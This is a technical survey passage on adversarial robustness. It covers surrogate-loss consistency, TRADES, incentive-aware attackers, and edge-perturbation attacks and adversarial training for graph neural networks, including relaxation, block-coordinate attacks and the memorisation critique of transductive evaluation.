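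A loss that is inconsistent for some distributions may still be consistent for the data at hand. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for data with a probability density, a loss such as the logistic is consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect the robust error. For two bell curves of equal width on a line, the best robust classifier is unique if $\epsilon$ is less than half the distance between their means. For two with the same mean and different widths, it is unique for every $\epsilon$. Frank also cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive $\epsilon$, although the best ordinary classifier is unique.

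Even with a consistent loss, training may have to get very close to the optimum before the robust error is small. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* proves an upper bound on the excess robust error, which is the amount above the best possible. If one label is at least three times as likely as the other at every input after an optimal attack, the bound for the logistic loss is about 20 times the excess worst-case loss. A loss within 0.01 of the optimum then guarantees a robust error within 20 percentage points of the best. The factor of 20 may not be the smallest possible.

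These results probably matter little for standard photograph benchmarks. Meunier and colleagues proved that the usual losses remain consistent if some classifier has zero robust error, and photographs of different classes seem to be far enough apart for such a classifier to exist at the usual limits on alterations. The problem could occur on noisier data, and changing the attacker's objective wouldn't solve it. With two classes, the margin attacker and the loss attacker choose the same alterations, so BETA training with the logistic loss fails on the same counterexample.

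### TRADES

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues derived another upper bound in *Theoretically principled trade-off between robustness and accuracy* (2019), where they introduced TRADES. They split the robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{clean error}+\text{share of inputs classified correctly but changeable}$$

An input is changeable if some allowed alteration changes its prediction. For two classes, let $f(x)$ be the score and $\phi$ the logistic loss. If an alteration changes the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x+\delta)$ have opposite signs, or one of them is zero, so their product is at most zero. Replacing each part with its surrogate gives, for any $\lambda>0$,

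$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\ln2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\phi\big(f(x)f(x+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

In TRADES, one term of the loss encourages accuracy on clean inputs and the other encourages stable predictions under perturbation. The attacker affects only the stability term and doesn't use the true label, so TRADES also isn't a game with one shared loss. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

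For several classes, TRADES adds the clean cross-entropy to a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities move under attack. Dividing this objective by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ doesn't quite give an upper bound on the robust error. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.51 on the clean image and 0.49 on the altered one, and a single wrong class has the rest. The prediction changes, so the robust error is 1. The clean loss is 0.673 and the divergence is only 0.0008, so with a weight of 5 the objective is 0.677, just below $\ln 2$. Dividing by 0.6 instead restores the bound at this weight, so the gap is small.

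TRADES is useful for balancing accuracy and robustness, but its advantage over PGD training depends on when training stops. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that PGD training with early stopping reached a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES against the same attack. Robey and colleagues also found the two methods within half a point of each other at their best checkpoints.

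### Attackers with aims of their own

BETA and TRADES change how each player pursues or prevents errors, but they still assume that the attacker benefits from every error. Early game models of spam filtering gave the attacker its own payoff, and *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) applied this idea to image classifiers with many classes.

A utility $u(y,y')$ describes the attacker's gain when the model assigns class $y'$ to an input of class $y$. He chooses the alteration in the usual perturbation set that gives him the highest utility. For example, a seller on an online market wants a product to look more expensive, not cheaper. Someone tampering with road signs may gain a lot from turning "stop" into "yield" and nothing from confusing two signs that drivers treat alike. An ordinary adversary is the special case in which every wrong class has a utility of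 1.

The learner rarely knows these utilities exactly, so Ehrenberg and colleagues let it specify a set $U$ of plausible ones and train against the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model misclassifies }x+\delta_u\}\big]$$

Here $\delta_u$ is the best alteration for an attacker with utility $u$. This is adversarial training if $U$ contains every utility between 0 and 1, and ordinary training if $U$ contains only the utility of an attacker with nothing to gain.

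On CIFAR-10, they measured what a learner loses by preparing for the worst attacker and meeting a milder one. An adversarially trained network had the following accuracies:

| Opponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gains from any wrong class | 45.5% |
| Gains from three wrong classes per true class | 58.5% on average |
| Gains from one wrong class per true class | 69.9% on average |
| None | 79.8% |

When there was no attacker, ordinary training reached 93.1% accuracy, 13.3 points higher than training that prepared for one. Ehrenberg and colleagues report that training against the right kind of opponent is much more effective than adversarial training and usually preserves more clean accuracy. They also found that wrong assumptions about the opponent reduce the benefit, though often by a manageable amount.

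How far to narrow $U$ depends on what the learner knows. A marketplace with years of records of manipulated listings may have good reason to ignore attacks that make products look cheap. A public image classifier has many possible attackers, and one with an unexpected aim could exploit the errors that training ignored. Accidental changes, such as dirt on a lens, are also a problem because they aren't aimed at a particular wrong class. A low robust error limits both how often a seller can make a product look more expensive and how often dirt makes it look cheaper, but a low error against a seller who wants higher prices limits only the first.

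## How the game and the bound change when the attacker edits edges

An attacker who may flip at most $\Delta$ pairs of nodes can turn the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$ into any graph in a finite set $\mathcal{B}_\Delta(\mathcal{G})$, which also contains $\mathcal{G}$ itself. In the game, the learner commits to $\theta$, the attacker replies with one graph from this set, and the learner pays the summed loss over the labelled nodes. In the bound interpretation, chance picks the graph. If $\ell_i$ is the loss at labelled node $i$, then for any distribution $q$ over the allowed graphs,

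$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\sim q}\Big[\sum_{i}\ell_i(\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}})\Big]\;\le\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}_\Delta(\mathcal{G})}\;\sum_{i}\ell_i(\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}})$$

The proof is the same as for images, but the attacker's set of moves changes, and so does the difficulty of finding the best one. Jin and colleagues name three difficulties specific to graphs: the structure is discrete, the nodes depend on each other, and it is hard to measure whether a change is imperceptible. The third weakens the assumption that every label stays correct. A person can check that an altered digit is still a 3, but can't look at a network of thousands of papers and see whether a few hundred edits have changed the correct label for one of them.

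### Discrete moves

Cora's 2,708 nodes form $2708\times2707/2=3{,}665{,}278$ pairs, so there are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two to flip. A computer that tested a thousand graphs per second would need about an hour for all single flips and 213 years for all pairs of flips. A budget of 5% of Cora's edges allows 271 flips, and the number of ways to choose them has more than 1,200 digits.

Because the set of allowed graphs is finite, a worst graph always exists, so Danskin's theorem still applies to an exact attack.

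Gradients are less reliable for edge edits than for pixel changes, as a small example shows. Take a node whose true class is positive and whose neighbours have features $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$. The model averages these features and classes the node as positive if the mean is at least zero.

| Edit | Neighbours afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1, +1, −1 | 1/3 |
| Delete a +1 | +1, −1 | 0 |
| Add a −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | 0 |
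| Delete a +1 and add a −1 | +1, −1, −1 | −1/3 |
| Delete both +1 | −1 | −1 |

No single edit makes the prediction wrong, but several pairs of edits do. An attacker who tried one edit at a time and checked only for errors would find none and might give up.

A gradient measures the effect of changing a tiny fraction of an edge. If the attacker adds a $-1$ neighbour with weight $u$, the mean becomes $(1-u)/(3+u)$, which has a slope of $-4/9$ at $u=0$. Extending that slope to a whole edge predicts a mean of $-1/9$ and an error, but the true mean is 0. The same calculation for deleting a $+1$ neighbour predicts a mean of $+1/9$, and the true mean is again 0. The gradient therefore makes the addition look twice as effective as the deletion, although both do equal damage.

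FGSM has no direct counterpart either. It changes every pixel at once, which is allowed because each pixel has its own limit. Adding or removing an edge at every pair of nodes where the gradient favors it would exceed any reasonable budget, so the attacker has to choose a few pairs from millions.

### One edited graph for every node

For images, the maximum of the average loss equals the average of the separate maxima. When all the nodes share one altered graph, this equality becomes an inequality:

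$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}\;\sum_i\ell_i(\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}})\;\le\;\sum_i\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}\;\ell_i(\theta,\tilde{\mathcal{G}})$$

A graph might contain two nodes like the one in the example, whose own features are both $+1$, with no common neighbours and no edge between them. With a total budget of two flips, the attacker can cause an error at either node but not both, so the worst case is one error. Taking the maximum at each node separately counts two errors, because it lets the attacker use the whole budget on each node. With 1,000 such nodes, the separate maxima add up to 1,000 errors, but the true worst case is still one.

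The right-hand side is a valid upper bound, and for some opponents it is the more useful number. A fraudster who wants one particular account reclassified will use every allowed edit on that account, and the safety of the other 999 doesn't help its owner. But the right-hand side can be far too pessimistic about the average accuracy of the whole system.

A single edge edit can also help the attacker at two nodes. If both nodes have a feature of $-1$, adding an edge between them gives each another $-1$ neighbour and lowers both means to 0. Deleting one edge at each node then causes both to be misclassified, so three flips are enough instead of four.

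The shared budget also affects what the learner can gain by randomising. Suppose that one model withstands every two-flip attack on the first node but none on the second, and that another model does the reverse. Whichever model the learner publishes, the attacker breaks the exposed node. If the learner tosses a coin and the attacker has to pick his graph before seeing the result, the expected number of errors falls from 1 to 1/2. With a separate budget for each node, the attacker would edit around both, and the coin toss would gain nothing. (A model that protected both nodes would be better still, if one exists.)

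### Dependent nodes

In a two-layer GCN, adding or removing an edge can change the prediction of every node within two edges of either end. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Graph Data Augmentation for Graph Machine Learning* that, because nodes are interconnected, a method that alters graph data typically modifies the whole dataset rather than a single example.

Dependence between nodes doesn't affect the bound on expected loss, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are related. It does affect how much the loss varies from draw to draw. Suppose 1,000 nodes all get their information through one hub, the hub relies on a single link, and noise deletes this link 1% of the time. The expected error is 1%, but in any one draw either no node fails or all of them do. For 1,000 images with independent noise and the same expected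 error, almost every draw would give between 0 and 20 errors. An operator who runs one graph should therefore also consider the worst-case loss, which limits the loss in every draw as long as the noise stays within the budget.

### Relaxing the flips and sampling them back

To search the enormous set of graphs with gradients, Xu and colleagues let each flip take any value between 0 and 1. A missing edge can then appear with a weight of 0.3, and an existing edge can shrink to 0.7. The altered matrix is still $A+C\circ S$, but $S$ may now contain fractions, and its entries above the diagonal must add up to at most $\Delta$. The attack has three parts:

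1. Take a gradient step that changes every entry of $S$ in the direction that raises the loss.
2. Project the result back onto the allowed values, and repeat from step 1.
3. After the last iteration, treat each entry as the probability of a flip and draw 20 real graphs. Discard those that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

The projection in step 2 subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every entry and then clips the results to between 0 and 1. If clipping alone satisfies the budget, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm uses bisection to find the $\mu$ that makes the clipped entries add up to $\Delta$. For example, suppose a gradient step leaves four entries at 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and $-0.1$, and the budget is one flip. Clipping alone gives a total of 1.9, which exceeds the budget. With $\mu=0.3$, the entries become 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the total is 1.

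Those values meet the budget only on average. If step 3 draws the two remaining flips independently, it selects both with probability $0.6\times0.4=0.24$ and exceeds the budget by one flip. The algorithm therefore draws repeatedly and discards graphs that exceed the budget.

Every real graph within the budget is also a relaxed graph, one whose entries are all 0 or 1. An exact maximum over the relaxed graphs therefore can't be lower than the maximum over the real ones. The sampled graph is only one of the real graphs, so its loss can't be higher than their maximum:

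$$\text{loss on the sampled graph}\;\le\;\max_{\text{real graphs}}\text{loss}\;\le\;\max_{\text{relaxed graphs}}\text{loss}$$

The two nodes from the example, again with features of $+1$, show both gaps. The loss at each node is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the mean of its neighbours' features, and the budget is one flip.

| Graph | Means | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1.081 |
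| Best real graph: one −1 neighbour added to one node | 0 and 1/3 | 1.233 |
| Best relaxed graph: half an edge to a −1 neighbour at each node | 1/7 and 1/7 | 1.249 |

The relaxed attacker reaches a slightly higher loss by splitting one flip between two edge additions, which no real attacker can do. When step 3 samples from the relaxed solution, each addition appears with probability 1/2. A quarter of the draws contain no flip and have a loss of 1.081, half contain one flip and reach the true maximum of 1.233, and a quarter contain both flips and exceed the budget. With 20 draws, the attack almost certainly finds the maximum in this case.

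On a real GNN, PGD may stop at a local maximum of the relaxed problem. The relaxed loss at that point can be above or below the true worst case, and its value alone isn't enough to tell which. The relaxation guarantees an upper bound only if the search over fractional edges is exact.

The upper bound also requires the relaxed model to agree with the real model on every real graph. A GCN meets this requirement automatically because its formula also works with fractional edges. Graph transformers, which let every node use information from every other node, often rely on neighbour counts or shortest-path lengths, which are defined only for whole edges. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) therefore makes this agreement the first of three requirements for a relaxation. The others are that the output varies continuously with the edge weights, with a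 gradient almost everywhere, and that the relaxation remains efficient to compute. If a transformer has one learned vector for nodes with two neighbours and another for nodes with three, the paper's relaxation gives a node with 2.4 neighbours 60% of the first and 40% of the second.

### Training against relaxed graphs

Xu and colleagues trained a GCN against this attack. In each of 1,000 iterations, they ran 20 PGD steps on $S$ and then updated the weights by one gradient step. Ordinary training needed only 200 iterations. They used cross-entropy for both players, following Mądry and colleagues, and doubled the hidden units from 16 to 32 to give the model more capacity.

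The training algorithm leaves out the sampling step, so the learner updates its weights on a graph with fractional edges. The attacker in training has more options than any real attacker, but its search may miss the most damaging one. The training loss is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound on the worst-case loss over real graphs.

They tested the method on Cora and on Citeseer, another citation network, with 140 and 120 labelled nodes for training and 1,000 test nodes. The figures are average error rates over five random splits, with a budget of 5% of the edges for both training and attack:

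| Training and test graph | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Adversarial, clean | 18.1% | 28.7% |
| Ordinary, attacked | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial, attacked | 22.0% | 32.2% |

Adversarial training removed about 60% of the damage on Cora and about half of it on Citeseer, and had almost no effect on the clean error. Image classifiers usually pay several points of clean accuracy for robustness, so this looks surprisingly good. (Gosch and colleagues later disputed how much of the gain comes from the attacks.)

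Xu and colleagues also varied the two budgets on Cora. The columns of the next table show the training budget, where 0% means ordinary training.

| Attack budget | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1% | 18.2% | 19.0% | 21.3% |
| 5% | 27.9% | 22.0% | 23.9% | 26.5% |
| 10% | 32.7% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 31.0% |
| 20% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 36.3% | 33.5% |

The protection depends heavily on guessing the attacker's budget. A model trained with a 5% budget gains almost no protection against a 10% attack, which is consistent with the bound, since the bound covers only graphs in the allowed set. But a model trained at 20% also has a higher error under the 5% attack than one trained at 5%, even though its perturbation set contains all the smaller attacks. The model with the lowest worst-case loss over the larger set need not be the best one for the smaller set. Xu and colleagues recommended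 training at 10%, because larger budgets reduced accuracy on the clean graph too much.

Xu and colleagues also built an attack for the reversed game, in which the learner retrains after seeing the altered graph. They proved the usual inequality for this game, that at the exact optimum a learner who moves second never has a higher loss than one who moves first. On Cora, the retrained GCN had the higher error, 30.8% under this attack compared with 28.0% for the fixed GCN under PGD. This does not contradict the inequality, which concerns optimal values of the loss, because these figures are test errors after approximate optimisation. Xu and colleagues warned that the retrained weights could be suboptimal.

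### Attacking a large graph in blocks

The relaxation needs a number for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that a full adjacency matrix takes 36 megabytes for the 2,800 nodes of Cora ML, a dataset related to Cora, 115 gigabytes for a citation graph of 169,300 arXiv papers, and 24 terabytes for a graph with 2.4 million nodes. The attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix.

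Their solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent or PR-BCD, considers only a random block of pairs at a time:

1. Draw a block of $b$ pairs at random and fix all other flips at zero.
2. Take a gradient step on the $b$ flip probabilities and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the pairs with the highest probabilities, replace at least half of the block with new random pairs, and return to step 2.
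4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs, continue the gradient steps on the final block, and sample a real graph.

Memory now grows with $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes a version in which step 4 draws several graphs and keeps the best one, as in the attack of Xu and colleagues.

The search examines only a small fraction of the node pairs in a large graph. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports an attack on the arXiv graph that used blocks of one million pairs, with 200 rounds of replacement and 50 further rounds on the best block. The graph has about 14 billion pairs, so the attack examined at most 1.4% of them. Such an attack can still succeed if many different edits do similar damage, because the attacker then needs to find only some of the harmful pairs.

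Measurements by Geisler and colleagues support this. On Cora ML, with a budget of 10% of the edges, PGD on the full matrix lowered the accuracy of a GCN from 82.7% to 66.2%, and PR-BCD lowered it to 64.5%. A greedy variant, which flips the node pairs with the largest gradients in each block, lowered it to 62.2%. PGD on the full matrix therefore left accuracy at least four points above the worst case, although it could adjust every node pair in the graph.

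Geisler and colleagues acknowledged that they cannot guarantee how close their attacks get to the worst case. They recommended monitoring the relaxation error, which is the attack strength lost when real edges replace fractional ones.

The saving in memory determines whether adversarial training is possible. Gosch and colleagues report that their training with a block attack needs less than 20 gigabytes on the arXiv graph and takes about ten seconds per pass, while the method of Xu and colleagues would need several terabytes.

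### Spending a shared budget

When an attacker edits a graph's edges, all the nodes share one limit on the number of flips, so a flip used on a node that the model already misclassifies is unavailable for the others. Image attacks don't have this tradeoff because each image has its own limit. The choice of attack loss therefore matters more for graphs than for images.

Suppose there are two classes, so that the cross-entropy at a node is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the score of the true class minus the score of the other. The attacker has one flip left, and it would lower the margin of any one of three nodes by 1. The table shows how much each choice would raise the cross-entropy and an alternative, $\tanh(-m)$:

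| Margin before the flip | Gain in cross-entropy | Gain in $\tanh(-m)$ | New error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (already wrong) | 0.970 | 0.004 | no |
| 0.2 (barely right) | 0.573 | 0.861 | yes |
| 5 (safely right) | 0.011 | 0.001 | no |

A cross-entropy attacker uses the flip on the first node and causes no new error. Because $\tanh$ is steep near zero and almost flat elsewhere, an attacker with a $\tanh$ loss uses the flip on the node at the decision boundary instead.

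Geisler and colleagues observed this waste on real graphs. With small budgets, cross-entropy attacks mostly changed nodes that the model already misclassified, and the loss often rose while accuracy stayed the same. They proposed the $\tanh$ loss, which, when there are several classes, uses the lead of the highest-scoring wrong class over the true one. In the PGD attack on Cora ML, switching from cross-entropy to this loss lowered the GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 66.2%. But when they tested a GNN with a built-in defence on the altered graphs, the cross-entropy attack did slightly better, leaving accuracy at 74.5%, compared with 75.8% for the $\tanh$ loss.

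A loss that ignores misclassified nodes didn't help PGD, which reached only 73.6% with it. Geisler and colleagues suspected that nodes then move back and forth across the boundary. Once a node is misclassified, its edges stop receiving gradient, the next projection reduces their probabilities, and the node may become correctly classified again. The $\tanh$ loss still rewards the attacker a little for pushing a misclassified node further past the boundary, so the node tends to stay misclassified after sampling.

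If the attacker maximises $\tanh$ while the learner minimises cross-entropy, the learner loses the bound on expected noisy loss, as with the margin attack on images. Gosch and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using the $\tanh$ loss for both players. Their choice also gives a bound on errors. A misclassified node has a lead $M_i$ of at least zero, so $1+\tanh(M_i)$ is at least 1 there, and it is never negative anywhere. Hence

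$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}\;(\text{number of errors})\;\le\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}}\;\sum_i\big(1+\tanh M_i(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})\big)$$

Each node adds at most 2 to the right-hand side. In the corresponding cross-entropy bound, a node whose true class has probability 0.001 adds about 10, so a few badly misclassified nodes can make that bound useless. However, a low $\tanh$ loss is weak evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate.

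### Random edge changes

The bound interpretation treats the edits as noise rather than an attacker's choices. Zhao and colleagues give everyday causes of wrong edges, such as a person who forgets to add a friend to a contact list, or a recommendation system that never shows some users a whole genre of films, which removes many related links at once. The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss under both kinds of noise, however strongly the changes depend on each other, as long as their number stays within the budget.

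Independent changes can break this condition. Suppose every pair in Cora flips with the same small probability, chosen so that the average number of flips is 271, and the learner trains with a budget of 271. The actual number of flips has a standard deviation of about 16 and exceeds the budget nearly half the time. In those draws the graph lies outside the perturbation set, so the bound doesn't apply. A relaxed attack that meets its budget on average can also sample graphs that exceed it, but the attack discards those graphs, while natural changes aren't filtered this way.

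A repair is possible if the loss lies between 0 and some maximum $B$. With $K$ for the number of flips,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\;\le\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}\in\mathcal{B}_\Delta(\mathcal{G})}\text{loss}\;+\;B\cdot\Pr(K>\Delta)$$

If the learner raises the budget from 271 to 320, the chance of exceeding it drops to about 0.2%. For the share of misclassified nodes, $B$ is 1, so the second term adds about 0.2 percentage points. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the repair doesn't work for it without further assumptions.

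DropEdge is a training method that deletes random edges in every pass, and whether it stays within an edge budget depends on how it samples them. Zhao and colleagues describe it both as dropping a fixed fraction of the edges and as dropping each edge independently with a fixed probability. Dropping exactly 5% of Cora's edges always deletes 271, which stays within a budget of 271. Dropping each edge independently with 5% probability exceeds that budget about half the time.

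DropEdge also differs from random flips in that it only deletes edges, while random flips in a sparse graph almost always add false ones. In Cora, only about one pair of nodes in 675 has an edge, so 271 random flips delete less than one edge on average. Uniform noise on pixels is more balanced because it brightens and darkens them equally often.

The bound can be extremely loose for a particular node. Suppose the node with neighbours $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$ is in a graph the size of Cora, where half of the remaining nodes have a feature of $-1$. An attacker with two edge flips can always cause it to be misclassified. Two random flips do so about once in seven million draws, because both have to involve this node.

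Larger budgets narrow the gap between random and worst-case edits, but it stays wide. Xu and colleagues compared their PGD attack with DICE, a simple rule that deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them. DICE is more harmful than random noise because every change it makes goes in a harmful direction. With 5% of the edges changed, DICE raised the error on Cora only from 18.2% to 18.9%, while PGD raised it to 28.0%. If random errors are the only concern, training against the worst-case graph prepares the model for a case that almost never occurs.

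### Perturbing features or hidden layers

Many methods avoid discrete moves by leaving the edges unchanged. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs. Two of them alter only node features. Only two others, both by Xu and co-workers, directly optimise the min–max objective over edges.

Feature perturbations work much as they do for images. The attacker adds a matrix $\Delta_X$ with a limited norm to the features, and gradient steps find a high loss without relaxation or sampling. The result bounds the expected loss under feature noise of the same size, such as measurement error. It doesn't bound the loss when the graph contains a false edge, because the attacker changes only features.

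Hidden-layer perturbations come closer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, observe that the first layer computes $AXW$ before its nonlinear step, so an edge change $\Delta_A$ has the same effect there as adding a matrix to the layer's values:

$$(A+\Delta_A)XW\;=\;AXW+\Delta_H,\qquad \Delta_H=\Delta_A XW$$

An attacker who may add any $\Delta_H$ up to a certain size can therefore produce any $\Delta_H$ within that size that an edge change would cause. LAT-GCN, an earlier method, trains against such changes to the first layer.

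The size of the limit is hard to choose. In the earlier three-node graph, nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and have features of $+1$. Suppose an attacker links $i$ to the isolated node $k$, whose feature is $-1$. With GCN weighting, this flip changes the sums at $i$, $j$ and $k$ by about $-0.67$, $-0.09$ and $+0.91$, a Euclidean length of 1.13. A smaller limit would miss this flip. But a limit of 1.13 also lets the attacker put the whole change on $j$ and lower its sum from 1 to $-0.13$, while no single flip in this graph lowers it below 1/3. The learner then trains against changes that no edit of the graph can produce, much as interval bounds prepare it for an attacker who sets every neuron separately.

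Even a large perturbation of the first layer's hidden values doesn't cover the whole attack, because flipping an edge also changes which neighbours the second layer combines. LAT-GCN leaves the second layer's edges unchanged. Yang and colleagues perturb the hidden values at every layer, which can represent both effects if each layer's limit is large enough. But the attacker can then choose a different change at each layer, while a real edge is either present in every layer or absent from every layer. The exact maximum loss over these perturbations would still be an upper bound on the loss after an edge attack, but the extra freedom makes it looser, and the gradient steps used in training may not find it.

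## Whether adversarial training on graphs produces robustness

Xu and colleagues reported that adversarial training removed about 60% of the damage that an edge attack did to a GCN on Cora, with no loss of clean accuracy. Gosch and colleagues concluded that most of this gain had little to do with the attacks. Their first objection is that all eight earlier works on their list used transductive learning, in which the model saw the clean graph, including the test nodes, during training, and the attacker then altered that same graph.

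### Memorising the clean graph

In this setting, a model can withstand every attack by ignoring the graph it receives. Take any trained GNN $f_\theta$, store the clean graph $\mathcal{G}$ next to it, and define a new model that always answers from the stored copy:

$$\tilde f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}})=f_\theta(\mathcal{G})\qquad\text{for every altered graph }\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$$

Let $E(f)$ be the number of errors that a model makes at the test nodes of the clean graph, and let $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ be the highest number it makes on any allowed graph. Gosch and colleagues proved in three steps that the memorising model solves the min–max problem:

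1. The attacker may leave the graph alone, so $E(f_\theta)\le E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$ for every $\theta$. The smallest clean error is therefore at most the smallest worst-case error.
2. The memorising model gives the same predictions on every graph, so $E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta)=E(f_\theta)$.
3. Choose the parameters $\theta^*$ with the fewest clean errors. Then $E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*})=\min_\theta E(f_\theta)\le\min_\theta E_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$.

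So no choice of parameters for the original GNN has a lower worst-case error. The proof holds for any budget, even if the attacker can rewrite every edge. But the model hasn't learned to tell false edges from real ones, and the stored graph doesn't contain new papers added to the citation network.

In inductive learning, the test nodes are new. The learner wants a low value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\mathcal{G}',y')}\Big[\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{G}}'\in\mathcal{B}(\mathcal{G}')}\;\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}}\mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal{G}}')_i\ne y'_i\}\Big]$$

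where $\mathcal{G}'$ is the graph after it has grown and $\mathcal{I}$ contains the new nodes. The model can't have stored edges that didn't exist during training. It also can't discard every change, because the real edges of the new nodes are changes too. Memorisation therefore no longer gives an optimal solution.

A stored copy of the old part of the graph could still help a little. If that part stays fixed apart from the attacker's edits, the model can undo any edit between two old nodes. But the attacker can use the whole budget on edges that touch new nodes, where the model has no record of the original edges.

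### Self-training on pseudo-labels

The proof shows what a model could do, but a GCN has no explicit memory in which to store a graph. In practice, the model got information about the clean graph through self-training, which the earlier experiments usually included. In self-training, the learner first trains a model normally on the few labelled nodes and uses it to predict the classes of all the others. It then trains a second model from scratch on every node, treating these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as true labels.

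In a transductive experiment, the pseudo-labels include predictions for the test nodes, computed on the clean graph. The second model therefore learns roughly the right label for each test node before the attacker changes anything.

To separate the effects of adversarial training and self-training, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora normally, with each method alone, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from self-training. Adding adversarial training to self-training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could lower robust accuracy. They found the same pattern with other architectures, with a 5% budget, and on Citeseer.

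They also showed that a more flexible model can come close to the perfect robustness in the proof. This model, GPRGNN, first applies a small neural network to each node's own features, which gives a matrix $H$. It then mixes these values over the graph:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat{A}^{k}H\Big)$$

Here $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix with the same scaling as in a GCN layer, so $\hat A^kH$ carries information across $k$ links. A GCN's weighting is fixed, but GPRGNN learns the coefficients $\gamma_k$. If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model does not use the edges.

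Gosch and colleagues trained this model on Cora with self-training and an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the clean graph and 81.7% under a PGD attack of that size. The strongest of three other attacks lowered it to 80.6%.

The model had learned to almost ignore the graph. It matched the words in each paper to that paper's pseudo-label and was then tested on the same papers. High robust accuracy in this setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle false edges around a node it hasn't seen.

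### Budgets that replace whole neighbourhoods

The second objection is that the perturbation sets in earlier work limited only the total number of edge changes, although each prediction depends mainly on a small neighbourhood. Gosch and colleagues calculate that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 neighbours and most nodes have fewer than three.

The figure of 798 seems to count every edge in both directions. With 2,810 nodes and an average of 5.68 neighbours, Cora-ML has about 7,980 undirected edges, and 5% of these is 399. The objection still holds with the corrected figure, because 399 is about 70 times the average number of neighbours. An attacker can replace every neighbour of many nodes and have edits left.

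When Gosch and colleagues attacked a self-trained GCN on Cora-ML with budgets of 10% and 25%, many of the nodes that changed class had received more edits than they had neighbours.

Training against such an attacker favours a model that ignores edges. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with only a global budget, the large learned coefficients were $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$, while those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. This held on all four citation networks for which they plotted the coefficients. A walk of two steps can go to a neighbour and come straight back, so the even terms mostly return a node's own information to it. The model had kept the features and suppressed most of what a node's neighbours could add.

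### Edits that change the right answer

Edits this large also make it less certain that the original labels stay correct. Gosch and colleagues cite their earlier work on synthetic graphs, where the rule that generates the data is known. In that work, they found that changing more edges at a node than it has neighbours usually changes the class that the evidence supports.

Their fit of a simple random-graph model to Cora helps explain why. In this model, two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability 0.63%, and two nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B. Each neighbour from A then multiplies the odds that a node belongs to A by $0.63/0.15=4.2$, and each neighbour from B divides them by 4.2.

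| Neighbours | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|
| Three from A | 74 to 1 |
| Three from A, one added from B | 18 to 1 |
| Three from A, four added from B | 1 to 4.2 |

After four additions, a perfect classifier given only the neighbours would predict B. Requiring it to predict A on this graph trains it not to use neighbours as evidence.

In one sense, false citations don't change a paper's label, however many are added. A paper on neural networks is still about neural networks, and its author would still want it classified correctly. But a classifier that receives only the altered graph can resist such an edit only by relying on the paper's text. Whether training should cover large edits therefore depends on how much the node features reveal on their own and on whether real attackers can make edits that large.

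### Local budgets and LR-BCD

A local budget limits the number of edge changes at each node. Gosch and colleagues combined it with the global budget and allowed at most $\lfloor d_u/2\rfloor$ changes at a node $u$ with $d_u$ neighbours. On the large arXiv citation graph, they allowed at most $\lfloor d_u/4\rfloor$.

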